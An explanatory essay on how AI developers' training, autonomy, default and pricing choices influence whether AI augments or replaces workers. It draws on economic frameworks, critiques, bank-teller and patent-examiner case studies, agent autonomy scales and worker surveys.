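# How product and training choices steer AI toward augmenting or replacing workers

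## Augmentation, automation and the choices a developer makes

Artificial intelligence can automate a task that a person used to do, or augment a person by making them more capable at work they still do. Both can happen within one job, and even within one product. AI developers influence the mix when they choose training data, decide how much a system does before it checks with anyone, and set a price.

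Whether AI augments or automates a task does not determine whether anyone loses a job. Replacement means that employers hire or keep fewer workers because AI does part of the work, and automating a task may or may not lead to it.

### A job as a bundle of tasks

Economists usually study these changes by treating a job as a bundle of tasks. An electrician, for example, runs cable, figures out why a breaker keeps tripping, writes up the repair and explains it to the client. A new machine seldom automates all of a job's tasks. More often it automates one, speeds one up or creates a new one, which changes the job somewhat.

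*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) describes a product that both automates and augments work. Schneider Electric, a global electrical services company, built an "Electrician's Assistant" on top of a large language model. Previously, engineers with graduate degrees went through sensor data and help tickets by hand, wrote maintenance reports, and translated them into the client's language. The tool now summarizes the data, drafts the recommendations and does the translation, so these tasks are automated except for the engineer's corrections. For diagnosis, the tool augments the technician's work. The technician sends in a picture of the faulty hardware, and the tool matches it against a large database of past problems and suggests what to try next, but the technician still does the troubleshooting.

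Electricians' new tasks came from older technologies. Ethernet networks, fiber-optic cable and lighting that responds to whether a room is occupied all need someone to plan, install and maintain them.

Engineers who use the assistant reportedly finish their maintenance reports in half the time. The effect on their pay is unknown. Acemoglu and colleagues expect demand for electricians and engineers to rise, but they had no wage data to test this prediction.

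### Five kinds of technology

The three economists, all at MIT, ask when a technology is "pro-worker", meaning that it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They sort technologies into five kinds and take most of their examples from electrical work.

| Kind | What it does | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | Makes workers more effective at tasks they already do | An electric cable stripper in place of a hand tool | Up or down | Ambiguous |
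| Capital-augmenting | Makes an existing machine better, cheaper or faster | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | Ambiguous |
| Automating | Moves a task from workers to a machine | A robot that installs cable | Down | No |
| Expertise-leveling | Lets less expert workers do a task that once needed experts | A pulse oximeter, which lets a medical technician read blood oxygen without a blood draw and a lab | Up for newcomers, often down for incumbents | Ambiguous |
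| New task-creating | Brings in work that needs new expertise | Ethernet, fiber optics, occupancy sensing | Up | Yes, unambiguously |

(Most people who talk about "augmentation" mean something wider than the first row. They usually include tools that let workers do things they could not do before.)

The verdicts in the last column assume that expertise pays only if people need it and it is scarce. Acemoglu and colleagues compare school crossing guards, who typically earn around $40,000 a year, with air traffic controllers, who earn about $145,000. Both keep people from being hit by moving vehicles, but a guard needs at most a few days of training and a controller needs years, so guards are much easier to replace.

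The cable stripper lets the electrician wire more rooms per hour, but if the price of wiring falls faster than output rises, the electrician earns less. A better stripper has the same problem. The robot is worse for the installer, because it takes the task away and makes the installer's knowledge of that task nearly worthless in the next job. Acemoglu and colleagues add that it matters which task a machine takes. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them hours, but went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, which threatened the storytelling that studios pay them for.

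Tools that narrow the gap in expertise between workers put those workers' interests in conflict. If the Electrician's Assistant lets a novice diagnose faults that previously only a veteran could, the novice gains and the veteran has a new competitor.

New tasks avoid this because almost nobody has the expertise at first, so there is no incumbent to undercut. They also shift work from machines to people, which raises labor's share of income (the part that goes to workers rather than owners of capital). The effect is large over time. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940.

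Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, but Acemoglu and colleagues count these as closer to more work than to new work, because the skills were already abundant and the pay was low. After 1980, much of the new expert work in the United States went to professionals, technicians and managers, while automation hit factory and clerical workers. So a technology can be "unambiguously" pro-worker in this sense and still do very little for the person whose task just disappeared. Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, and Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, go further and doubt that anyone can tell from a technology itself whether it is pro-worker.

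### From language model to product

Each decision a developer makes about training and product design can tilt a system toward doing the work alone or doing it with someone. The developer cannot, however, create a new task on demand.

A language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, the developer runs a huge amount of text through the network and adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts the next piece well. This gives the model broad knowledge that isn't specific to any particular job.

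The choice of data already matters here, as it does in later training. *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (Unger and Narayanan, 2026) points to a shortage of "process traces", or records of the steps in a piece of work. A model trained on a thousand Renaissance paintings and none of the sketches may generate another painting, but it will not be able to talk a painter through making one. Software is an exception because public code repositories preserve the revisions. Unger and Narayanan imagine a world without open-source software, where developers had trained coding models to output finished machine code that programmers could not read or edit. They think programmers would have found that such a model replaced their abilities instead of amplifying them. For electricians, the equivalent of a code repository would be a file of old faults that lists each test somebody ran, in order, and what it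 ruled out.

General-purpose models tend to lack that sort of material. An MIT Sloan report on a panel where Acemoglu spoke lists this gap among the barriers to tools for electricians, teachers and plumbers, who need reliable systems with data from their own trade. But better process data does not guarantee augmentation. Unger and Narayanan point out that companies are already rushing to collect it, some by studying their own employees, and often to automate the work fully.

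After pretraining, developers train the model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times. A test program, a human rater or another model gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and the developer's software adjusts the network to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Suppose the developer of an electrical tool rewards only a correct final report. The model then earns nothing for asking the technician a question or for laying out the evidence so that the technician can catch a mistake. According to Unger and Narayanan, the dominant pattern in the field is to evaluate the final output and not treat the steps along the way as part of the performance. A developer could instead reward how well a person does with the model's help, though that is slower and more expensive to measure.

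The trained model then goes into a product, where ordinary software determines which files and tools it can reach, how many steps it can take before stopping, and what a person sees. A copilot offers suggestions or drafts as a person does the task step by step, while an agent carries out many steps toward a goal on its own and comes back with results or questions. The same model can power either. Schneider's engineers can change the recommendations before anything happens. If the model had permission to order the parts and send the report without an engineer reading it, the engineers' job would be very different.

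Speed also matters, because users can't have a conversation with a very slow model and can at best delegate to it. Unger and Narayanan compare such a model to a person who leaves the room for 20 minutes every time someone asks a question.

Default settings are the least noticeable of these decisions. A tool for diagnosing electrical faults might, by default, show its diagnosis immediately or prompt the technician for a guess first. Customers could change the setting, so the default matters to the extent that they leave it alone.

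Pricing affects the developer's incentives more than the user's. A developer that charges for each employee who uses its product loses revenue when a customer cuts staff. One that charges for each finished job loses nothing when the customer removes a worker who used to take part, and it has a reason to make that worker unnecessary.

A developer's choices do not bind the employer who buys the product. A firm whose engineers write reports twice as fast can take on more clients or lay off some of the engineers.

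### Where the argument comes from

People were arguing about this long before language models. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, proposed a close partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between. He based part of his case on a record he kept of his own working hours in 1957, when he found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went to getting into a position to think: finding information, converting figures so that he could compare them, and plotting graphs. He admitted that this was a sample of one. Licklider wanted to automate such clerical tasks in order to augment the scientist.

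Licklider also described some large computer systems of the 1950s in which engineers had aimed at full automation and fallen short, leaving human operators to fill the gaps. In those systems, he wrote, "the men who remain are there more to help than to be helped." He conceded that the partnership between people and computers might be temporary, since machines might eventually outdo the human brain at most things. He guessed that the interim would last 15 years, but said it could be 10 or 500.

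Engelbart (1963), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, set out a program for "augmentation", by which he meant increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. He treated the person, the tools, the language and concepts the person thinks with, the methods of work, and the training that makes all of these usable as a single system to be designed. One of his examples was an imaginary typewriter that could copy passages from old drafts. It would save some typing, but its bigger effect would be to change the whole method of writing, because a writer could put down thoughts in any order and rearrange them later. On this view, a developer who ships a tool without addressing methods and training has done only part of the work.

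Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, treats the choice between augmenting and replacing workers as a question of economic power. The name refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, argues that the more closely machines imitate people, the better they substitute for them, which shifts bargaining power from workers to whoever controls the machines. A society could in principle share the gains, but people whose labor nobody needs would have little leverage if the sharing stopped. He describes the trap as "an equilibrium where those without power have no way to improve their outcomes".

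Brynjolfsson thinks technologists, managers and policy-makers are all tempted to automate work rather than augment workers. Researchers are drawn to copying human abilities because people already show that those abilities are possible. Managers can easily test a machine on a known task without changing the rest of the business. He believes they are passing up the larger gains that come from helping people do new things. If an inventor had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had unlimited clay pots and plenty of leisure, but no modern medicine.

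He also argues that automating a whole job is very hard. Reading mammograms is only one of 27 tasks that a standard US occupational database lists for radiologists. When he and two colleagues examined 950 occupations, they found none in which machine learning could do every task. That study predates today's language models, so it is weak evidence about them. The history of wages is stronger evidence, since median hourly pay has risen more than tenfold since 1820, through two centuries of new machinery.

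The dispute today is partly about what AI is for. Unger and Narayanan say that the dominant program in Silicon Valley treats AI almost entirely as a way to automate human labor. OpenAI defines its goal, artificial general intelligence, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". But in May 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company wants to build "tools to augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them". The two statements are hard to reconcile, and neither is evidence of how the company's products affect jobs.

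Acemoglu and colleagues make a practical case for augmentation. They argue that an automation tool has to be nearly flawless, whereas an adviser can be wrong occasionally and still be useful, as long as an expert is there to notice the errors. This was reasonable for the systems they had in mind, but the argument weakens as AI becomes more reliable, and they openly doubt that AI will soon outperform people at everything.

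*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) calls the distinction between augmentation and automation conceptually vague and short of empirical tests, and asks why people contest the automation of office work when they often accept the automation of manual work. The complaint about vagueness has some merit. The same feature of Schneider's tool can be described as automating the drafting of a report or as augmenting an engineer whose job is to keep a factory running.

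### Skill, control and employment

A better way to judge a product is by what happens to the people who work with it. One outcome is skill, meaning whether the technician gets better at diagnosing faults over the years and can still find them when the tool is down.

Developers also choose who controls the work, meaning who decides what to do and what counts as done, and whether the worker can overrule the system. Acemoglu and colleagues contrast Empowerment Companion, an assistant for custodial workers that suggests cleaning methods and uses a camera to check that the job meets the contract, with the Flex app, which Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the underlying technology is much the same and that the companies' intentions differ. They say they cannot predict whether employers will use Empowerment Companion for surveillance too.

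The last is employment, which covers how many people firms hire and keep, and what they pay them. It doesn't necessarily change with the other two. Even if Schneider's engineers kept all their skill and authority over the reports, the company could still decide it needs fewer of them.

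## What the design of a tool can and cannot decide about jobs

Two critics of the framework from Acemoglu and colleagues think developers can do little through design to make AI good for workers. Karthik Tadepalli argues that AI's effect on labor is a property of the economy, so nobody can build it into a tool. The economist Joshua Gans doubts that the framework defines what a pro-worker tool would be.

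### Scarcity and demand

Under the framework, tools should expand what workers can do and make their expertise more valuable, but expanding what workers can do can make their expertise less scarce and therefore less valuable. Gans compares this with schooling. When only a few people could read and write, those few did very well. Once schools taught everybody, literacy stopped being special. By the framework's logic, mass education has mixed effects on workers, yet Gans can't recall anyone calling it bad for them.

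Universal literacy presumably did hurt professional scribes, so the comparison doesn't refute the framework. But it shows that helping workers in general and helping the workers who already have the skill are different goals, and a designer may have to choose between them.

Tadepalli objects that a tool that augments workers can still reduce jobs if customers don't buy much more of what they produce. Fertilizer raises a farm's output without automating any of the farmer's tasks, so it usually counts as augmentation. But people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, and the same harvest now takes fewer farm workers.

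Nineteenth-century data fit this. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, reports that output per worker in American corn, oats and wheat grew by 2.3 to 2.6 percent a year in the second half of the century. In cotton textiles and steel it grew by about 3 percent. Agriculture's share of employment fell, while jobs in textiles and steel multiplied. Productivity grew at similar rates, but people responded differently to cheaper cloth than to cheaper grain.

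### The arithmetic

A small model makes the point exact. Suppose 100 people make 100 units of something, and their wages are the only cost.

1. A tool multiplies each worker's output by g, so a unit takes 1/g as much labor as before.
2. Competition forces firms to pass on the whole saving, so the price also falls to 1/g of its old level.
3. Customers buy more. The price elasticity of demand, e, measures how much more: at e = 2, a 1 percent price cut raises sales by about 2 percent. If e is the same at every price, sales grow by the factor g^e.
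4. The number of workers needed is total sales divided by output per worker, so employment changes by g^e / g, which is g^(e-1).

Employment therefore grows if e is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. With g = 1.25, the price drops by 20 percent whatever e is, and the rest follows:

| Elasticity (e) | Units sold | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 112 | 89 |
| 1 | 125 | 100 |
| 2 | 156 | 125 |

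A gain of 25 percent is realistic. Most experiments in real workplaces find gains of 15 to 30 percent, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and controlled studies usually find 20 to 60 percent. A tool that halves the time for one task can easily produce a gain in this range for the whole job. If an engineer used to spend two days of a five-day week on reports and now spends one, the same week's work takes four days, and g is 1.25. Bigger gains widen the difference between outcomes. At g = 2, the elasticities of 0.5 and 2 give 71 and 200 jobs.

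The designer has a lot of influence over g and very little over e. (Not none, because a tool that improves the quality of the work can attract customers too.)

### Where the assumptions fail

Labor is rarely the only cost. If wages are half the cost of a unit and materials and rent make up the rest, the tool cuts the price by 10 percent instead of 20. At e = 2, sales then rise only to about 123 units, which 99 people can produce, so the industry loses one job instead of gaining 25.

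Firms don't always cut prices, either. A firm with little competition can leave its price unchanged, sell the same 100 units with 80 workers, and keep the savings as profit.

Elasticity also changes over time. Bessen pictures customers ranking a product's uses by value, with a first set of clothes worth a lot and curtains less. While cloth is expensive, a price cut lets people buy it for many uses they had been doing without. VoxEU's *Automation and jobs* reports that the average adult had one set of clothing in the early 1800s, while most people had full closets by the mid-1900s. American output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century and consumption rose a hundredfold, so the work took roughly three times as much labor. Demand then became saturated. Makers of broadwoven textiles in the United States employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958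 and 16,000 in 2011. Trade took some of those jobs, but Bessen attributes most of the loss to technology and changing demand. A designer who relied on the nineteenth-century record would have wrongly expected better looms to keep creating jobs.

The arithmetic works only if the extra output still needs people, and this last assumption matters most for AI. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) makes it a second condition, requiring that technology be a poor substitute for labor as well as that demand respond strongly to price. Economists measure how easily technology can replace labor by the elasticity of substitution. If that elasticity is low, say 0.5, and the person and the machine have equal weight in the work, doubling the machine's efficiency raises output by only a third, because the person becomes the bottleneck. If the two were perfectly interchangeable, output would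 rise by half, and the firm could keep growing by adding machines alone.

Tadepalli overstates the case a little, because whether a job still needs a person depends partly on design. If it doesn't, no amount of extra demand will help the workers who used to do it. Acemoglu and colleagues make this point with their example of a cable-laying robot, where orders for cabling could soar without any of the new work going to electricians.

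### Bank tellers

Economists like the example of the cash machine because the obvious prediction, that it would reduce the number of bank tellers, was wrong. Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, writes that a withdrawal or deposit cost the bank 27 cents at a machine and $1.07 with a teller. From 1975 to 2000, the number of machines per million Americans rose from 31 to 1,135. Tellers per branch fell from 21 to about 13, yet total teller employment did not decline for any prolonged period before 2010. The standard explanation, published by the World Economic Forum (2016), is that the machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened many more.

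The figures on bank tellers are less impressive than the story. Oks quotes David Autor's figures, which show that tellers per branch fell by more than a third between 1988 and 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by more than 40 percent. With a one-third cut and a 40 percent increase, 100 tellers would become about 93, so new branches roughly made up for thinner staffing. Deregulation explains some of the new branches. Tellers also moved into selling loans and credit cards, which gave banks another reason to keep them.

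Smartphone banking apps later gave most customers little reason to visit a branch. The United States had 332,000 full-time tellers in 2010 and 164,000 in 2022, while branches per person have fallen by nearly 30 percent since 2009. Teller jobs fell faster than branches per person, so the remaining branches must have employed fewer tellers as well. The pandemic made the drop steeper, so phones did not cause all of it. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) still offers cash machines as an example of a feared technology that created new kinds of work, without mentioning the later drop in teller jobs.

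Tadepalli concludes that the biggest threat to a job often comes from a product that was not designed to replace it. Apple, for example, did not design the iPhone to imitate a bank teller. The arithmetic above does not account for such products because it holds the quality and price of close substitutes constant.

That seems right about the phone but less so about the app. Software that accepts a photographed check does a teller's task, with the customer doing some of the work, and the banks that commissioned it knew it would. Still, the designers of cash machines could not have protected tellers from that software.

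### Patent examiners

The patent case is closer to today's AI tools. A patent examiner has to find "prior art", the earlier documents that show whether an invention is new. With keyword searches, this could take a full day of searching through thousands of documents for one application. More Like This, which the US Patent and Trademark Office introduced in 2021, lets the examiner mark a document as relevant and finds others with related concepts, even if they use different words. It returns results in seconds, while the old search tool took hours.

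Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively call the tool pro-worker because it could free examiners to exercise judgment and make deeper comparisons than they could before. They add that if it only speeds up existing tasks, it may just save labor. Tadepalli argues that if the verdict depends on whether the office later hires fewer examiners, nobody awarding a research grant or a prize could certify the tool as pro-worker in advance.

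So far the office has not used the tool to shrink its corps of examiners. Their number fell from 8,599 in fiscal 2024 to 8,516 in March 2025, a drop that Sughrue's *USPTO update eleven months into the new administration* (2025) links to a federal hiring freeze and pressure on remote work. The office then won an exemption from the freeze. Robertson's *USPTO seeks to add more than 1,000 examiners in FY26 budget proposal* (2025) reports that the office planned to hire patent and trademark examiners while eliminating 265 other positions. By April 2026 the office was about halfway to its hiring goal (USPTO, 2026).

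The software doesn't deserve the credit for this. The office had 776,995 unexamined applications in April 2026, more than a year and a half of new filings at the 2025 rate, so examiners could spend any time they saved on the backlog. The office also isn't a firm in a competitive market. It sets fees to recover its costs, and a faster search does not automatically make a patent cheaper. When the backlog is short, the office faces a harder choice between improving examinations and employing fewer examiners.

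Examiners used to decide whether to use the tool, but their employer has since taken that choice away. By June 2024, almost 80 percent of examiners had tried at least one AI search feature, and in July 2025 the office made AI search mandatory for every application, as its director told Congress. *Oversight of the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* (Squires, 2026) also lists "reduced contract dependencies" among the benefits of AI, so outside contractors may have lost work even though examiners did not.

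### What design still reaches

Acemoglu and colleagues already concede much of this, since they classify three of their five kinds of technology as having ambiguous effects on workers. Their stronger reply is that a count of jobs leaves out who does the work and what it pays.

They imagine three tools for aircraft mechanics, an occupation that had 161,000 workers and median pay of $79,000 in the United States in 2024. The Automator uses cameras and sensors to guide an untrained person through each repair, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" can do it. The Assistant suggests tests and procedures to a trained mechanic and generates practice cases. Liftoff helps mechanics retrain to work on spacecraft, a field in which almost nobody has expertise yet.

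If the Automator and the Assistant both raise output per mechanic by 25 percent, and airlines respond to the lower cost in the same way, both tools lead to the same number of jobs. But with the Automator, pay falls even if airlines hire more people, because they have no reason to pay for training that the work doesn't need. With the Assistant, the work still requires a trained mechanic, although novices may start to compete with veterans.

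Something like the Automator has already happened to taxi drivers. Ride-hailing apps let people work as drivers without knowing a city's streets or having a taxi medallion, and the expertise of existing drivers lost much of its value. The number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose from about 289,000 in 2000 to 780,000 in 2018, while their earnings fell from 67 to 55 percent of the national average. (The paper's text gives the rise in employment as about 60 percent, but its counts imply 170 percent.)

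That was bad for the drivers who knew the streets, but hundreds of thousands of others got a job they evidently preferred to their alternatives. This is Gans's schooling problem again, and the framework doesn't solve it. A designer can keep expertise scarce or spread it, and keeping it scarce protects today's experts but hurts newcomers and customers. Even Liftoff only postpones the conflict, as Acemoglu and colleagues admit, since its first trainees will be incumbents in a few years.

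The reply is strongest on control. A designer can rule out some ways of working but can't make anyone adopt the ones that remain. Unger and Narayanan, for example, want "white box" agents, which reveal their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties so that people can step in partway through. An employer can't easily add this transparency to a product that only delivers finished answers, but can easily make it useless by giving workers no time to look or no authority to change anything.

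Much also depends on who sets the product up. Neely (2026), in *Beyond automation*, summarizes an argument by three researchers for the business school INSEAD. They argue that an agent that monitors work and escalates problems concentrates authority in a manager, while one that helps colleagues coordinate directly spreads it. Neely writes that in most organizations this choice is made by whoever configures the agent, usually a project team with a local problem to fix. The evidence is indirect. Across roughly 3,000 large American companies between 2010 and 2019, adopting tools such as Slack and Jira was followed by fewer managers per employee. That finding doesn't show where the authority went, and the data predate AI agents.

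### Growth instead of labels

Gans argues that if tools that keep people skilled and in charge are so valuable, developers should already be selling them. Gans therefore asks what market failure is preventing this, meaning some cost or benefit that prices leave out, such as the damage from pollution. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest one. Workers who are hard to replace can claim a share of a firm's profits, so managers may automate their tasks to capture that share, even if the firm becomes less productive overall. This is the kind of explanation Gans asks for, though it concerns employers' motives more than the design of tools.

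Tadepalli accepts policies that work on such incentives, for example taxing payroll and software equally, but calls them redistribution, which understates their effect. A tax change that makes employing people relatively cheaper would also affect which tools firms want to buy, and eventually which ones developers build.

Katherine Kellogg and Rama Ramakrishnan suggest in MIT Sloan's *Stop debating automation vs. augmentation*, from October 2026, that firms stop sorting tasks into "automate" and "augment". They argue that the distinction made sense when AI helped with one task at a time, but agents can now carry out whole workflows. They advise leaders to pick a few valuable workflows, redesign them around what agents do well, and put the gains into new products, services and markets as well as lower costs.

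In effect, they are telling firms to find new demand instead of waiting for lower prices to bring it in. This is sensible for a single company and could create jobs. But some of a company's growth comes from taking customers from rivals, which adds nothing to the industry's total demand, and agents may do much of the new work. Even without the labels, somebody still has to decide what the agent does, who supervises it and what happens to the time it saves.

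Those decisions fall to different people, and some of the results are up to nobody in particular:

| Outcome | What the designer controls | What the employer controls | What the market decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can do the work | How much training a user needs | Whom to hire and train | How many other people offer the same skill |
| Skill | Which parts of the task the user still practices | Time for training and for work without the tool | Which skills keep their value |
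| Control | Which steps a user can see, change or refuse | Whether use is mandatory, who configures the tool, and whether managers monitor staff with it | Whether workers can leave for better terms elsewhere |
| Pay | Whether the work still needs scarce expertise | How to share the savings | The price of the output and the going wage |
| Number of jobs | Whether the work still needs a person, and how much more each person produces | Whether saved time goes into lower prices, better work or a smaller staff | How much more customers buy, and whether another product makes the service unnecessary |

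## Choosing how much the AI decides: copilot or agent

A developer with a trained model still has to choose the product's autonomy level, meaning how much it decides and does without a person. A copilot has a low level and an agent a high one, but many products fall in between, and a product's name doesn't reliably show its level. Lassiter and Bent (2026) found in *Defining AI Agents* that researchers have no standard definition of "agent". OpenAI uses the word for systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic uses it for systems in which a language model directs its own process and chooses its own tools.

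Lassiter and Bent describe a study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent. Others hesitated to type a request because they couldn't tell how much the agent would do in response. The researchers called this "prompt gambling".

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies agents by the role left to the user. It lists the controls a product needs at each level and gives examples from June 2025.

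| Level | User's role | Who does what | Controls the product needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and works, and the AI helps on request | The user manages the plan, and the AI acts only when the user calls on it or approves | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan, and they divide the work | Either can hand control to the other, and both see the same record of progress | OpenAI's Operator, which uses a web browser |
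| 3 | Consultant | The AI plans and does most of the work, and asks for the user's expertise and preferences | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no | Google's Gemini Deep Research |
| 4 | Approver | The AI involves the user only when it gets stuck or wants to do something risky | Approval requests for consequential actions, and settings for when to ask | Devin, a programming agent |
| 5 | Observer | The AI does everything | An emergency off switch | The AI Scientist, a research system |

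The product called Operator is at level 2, where the user is a collaborator, and GitHub's Copilot Agent is at level 3.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the system is. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run alone on a simple job. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to act on an intention. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background all day.

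So an employer that wants to keep people involved doesn't have to buy a worse model. At level 4, though, autonomy is harder to separate from capability. An agent that asks its user for help when it gets stuck will ask less often each time the developer installs a better model, so the product can move toward level 5 without anyone deciding that it should.

### One monthly report at five levels

Suppose a company's controller, who is in charge of its accounts, is writing the monthly report that compares income and spending with the budget. Freight costs are far over budget this month because a supplier was late and the factory paid for air shipping.

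At level 1, the controller goes through the accounts, notices the freight costs and asks the AI for the largest invoices. The AI lists them and suggests a formula for the comparison. The controller works out what happened and writes the explanation.

At level 2, the AI drafts a plan and the controller edits it. The controller keeps the freight question and assigns the AI to match payments to bank statements. They work at the same time in a shared file. When the AI matches some payments wrongly, the controller takes that part back.

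At level 3, the AI does the matching, finds the air shipment and asks whether it was a one-off. The controller answers, then comments on the draft, but cannot edit it directly.

At level 4, the AI concludes on its own that the shipment was a one-off and writes that in the report. It contacts the controller twice, for a bank login and for permission to send the report to management.

At level 5, the report simply goes out. The controller can read a log of what the system did and can switch it off.

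Now suppose the supplier is going bankrupt and there will be many more air shipments. The controller would probably find this out at levels 1 and 2, and has a fair chance at level 3 because the AI asks. At level 4, the controller sees a finished report with a plausible sentence about freight and a request to approve it. The freight question needs judgment, but a busy controller may approve the report without much thought.

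All five versions could use the same model with access to the same accounts. In their own example, Feng and colleagues use one model, one set of tools and one research request at every level.

### A separate level for each stage

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a 1978 report on operating underwater vehicles remotely. At the bottom level, the person does the whole job. At the middle levels, the computer lists options, recommends one, or carries one out if the person approves. At higher levels, it acts unless the person stops it in time, or acts and reports afterwards. At the top level, it decides everything, including whether to tell anyone.

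Feng and colleagues' scale strongly resembles this one, though they don't cite it and instead credit a more recent framework by Morris and colleagues. Their operator, approver and observer roles all have close counterparts on the older scale. The middle of their scale is newer, because computers in 1978 could not discuss a plan with a user. Their scale omits the older one's distinction between a system that acts only after a person approves and one that acts unless a person objects. If the controller is at lunch, only the second system would send the report without waiting for them to return.

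A single number also hides a lot. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Each stage can have its own level. A designer might set up the controller's report like this:

| Stage | In the monthly report | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
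| Gathering | Collect ledgers, invoices and bank statements | 4 | The controller can check totals against the source |
| Analyzing | Compare with the budget and flag large differences | 3 | The controller knows which differences matter |
| Deciding | Explain the freight costs and predict next month's | 1 | The answer depends on facts that are not in the accounts |
| Acting | Send the report to management | 4 | Approving takes seconds, and the company can't unsend it |

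This product would save the controller most of the time spent on clerical work but leave the judgment to them. Calling it "a level 3 agent" would overlook the one stage that the designer deliberately left to a person.

A designer choosing the level for a stage needs to know how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether the person knows something the system doesn't. Feng and colleagues suggest level 1 for high-stakes expert work and for people who are learning a skill. Level 2 suits work that includes parts the AI does unreliably or parts people value doing themselves. They recommend level 4 for jobs with many small, low-stakes decisions. Level 5 may make sense inside a simulation, where mistakes can't affect the outside world, or where a person's involvement would make the result worse.

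They also propose a test in which the developer first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If the agent falls short of a target success rate, a tester approves or rejects its actions, then gives it advice in later rounds, and so on until it reaches the target. The amount of help it needed determines its level.

Feng and colleagues wanted to keep an agent's ability separate from the autonomy its developer gives it, but the test mixes them up. An agent can fail the first round because it can't do the work or because its developer made it wait for approval. The test also shows only the minimum help an agent needs, so passing without help doesn't mean the agent should write the freight explanation alone.

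They also propose an "autonomy certificate", in which an outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate. A developer that changed the model, the tools or the setting would have to renew it. The certificate is intended for safety, but an employer could also use it to find out how much of a job a product would take over.

### What workers asked for

Feng and colleagues rate products. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, rate tasks, by how much human involvement each one needs. Their Human Agency Scale runs in the opposite direction, from least human involvement to most:

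- H1: the AI handles the task entirely on its own.
- H2: the AI needs a little human input to do its best.
- H3: the AI and the person are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: the AI needs human input to complete the task.
- H5: the AI can't function without continuous human involvement.

Shao and colleagues associate H1 and H2 with automation and the other three levels with augmentation. They don't consider a higher level better in itself.

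Between January and May 2025, 1,500 workers in 104 occupations rated tasks from their own occupations, covering 844 tasks that people do on computers. Before rating, they gave a short spoken interview about their work and were prompted to think about job security and enjoyment. Separately, 52 AI experts rated what was technically feasible.

For 46 percent of the tasks, workers on average leaned toward letting AI do all of the work. The most common reason, selected in 69 percent of favorable answers, was to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, workers leaned toward this for only 17 percent of tasks. One said they wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious but do "no content creation".

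Workers most often chose equal partnership in 47 of the 104 occupations. They chose more human involvement than the experts thought necessary for nearly half of the tasks and less for about a quarter. The two groups agreed on the other 27 percent. The experts put 16 occupations mostly at H1, including computer programmers and travel agents.

Shao and colleagues call the workers' choices "desired" levels, but they asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". An editor who loves editing but believes AI could do it alone should answer that no collaboration is needed. The partnership result therefore mixes what workers want with what they thought AI could do in early 2025. The question about handing over the whole task is a better measure of their wishes.

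That distinction matters because workers' opinions of AI may have changed since the survey. When Shao and colleagues asked workers how they envisioned using AI, 28 percent expressed some fear or negative feeling. Of those, 45 percent didn't trust AI to be accurate or reliable, and 23 percent feared for their jobs. Better models should reduce the distrust but could easily increase the fear of job loss.

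There is little sign that workers' wishes guide what developers build. Shao and colleagues matched companies backed by the startup investor Y Combinator to the tasks in their survey and found them spread fairly evenly across tasks that workers did and didn't want to automate. About 41 percent of the matches involved tasks with low worker demand. (A language model did the matching from short company descriptions, so these figures are rough.)

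*From Tool to Agent* (2026) points out that preference studies examine what workers want AI to do, not the authority and accountability that a deployed system actually gives them. Finding out how people use AI in practice requires usage data.

### The same model in different products

Much of the detailed usage data comes from Anthropic, which sells the products it studies and uses its own model, Claude, to read and label the transcripts. Its Economic Index reports cover three main products. Claude.ai is a chat service, Cowork is an agent for office work, and Claude Code is an agent built for programming that people also use for other things.

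In June 2026 Anthropic compared Claude Code with chat and Cowork combined. Claude rated each conversation from 1 to 5 for how much the AI decided on its own. The average rating was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, and it was higher for 26 of the 31 kinds of output, such as scripts, presentations and translations.

About a third of the difference arises because people use the products to make different things. The rest comes from people delegating more of the same kind of task. Requests for blog posts and articles were similar, for example, but the median conversation in chat and Cowork had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single prompt from the user.

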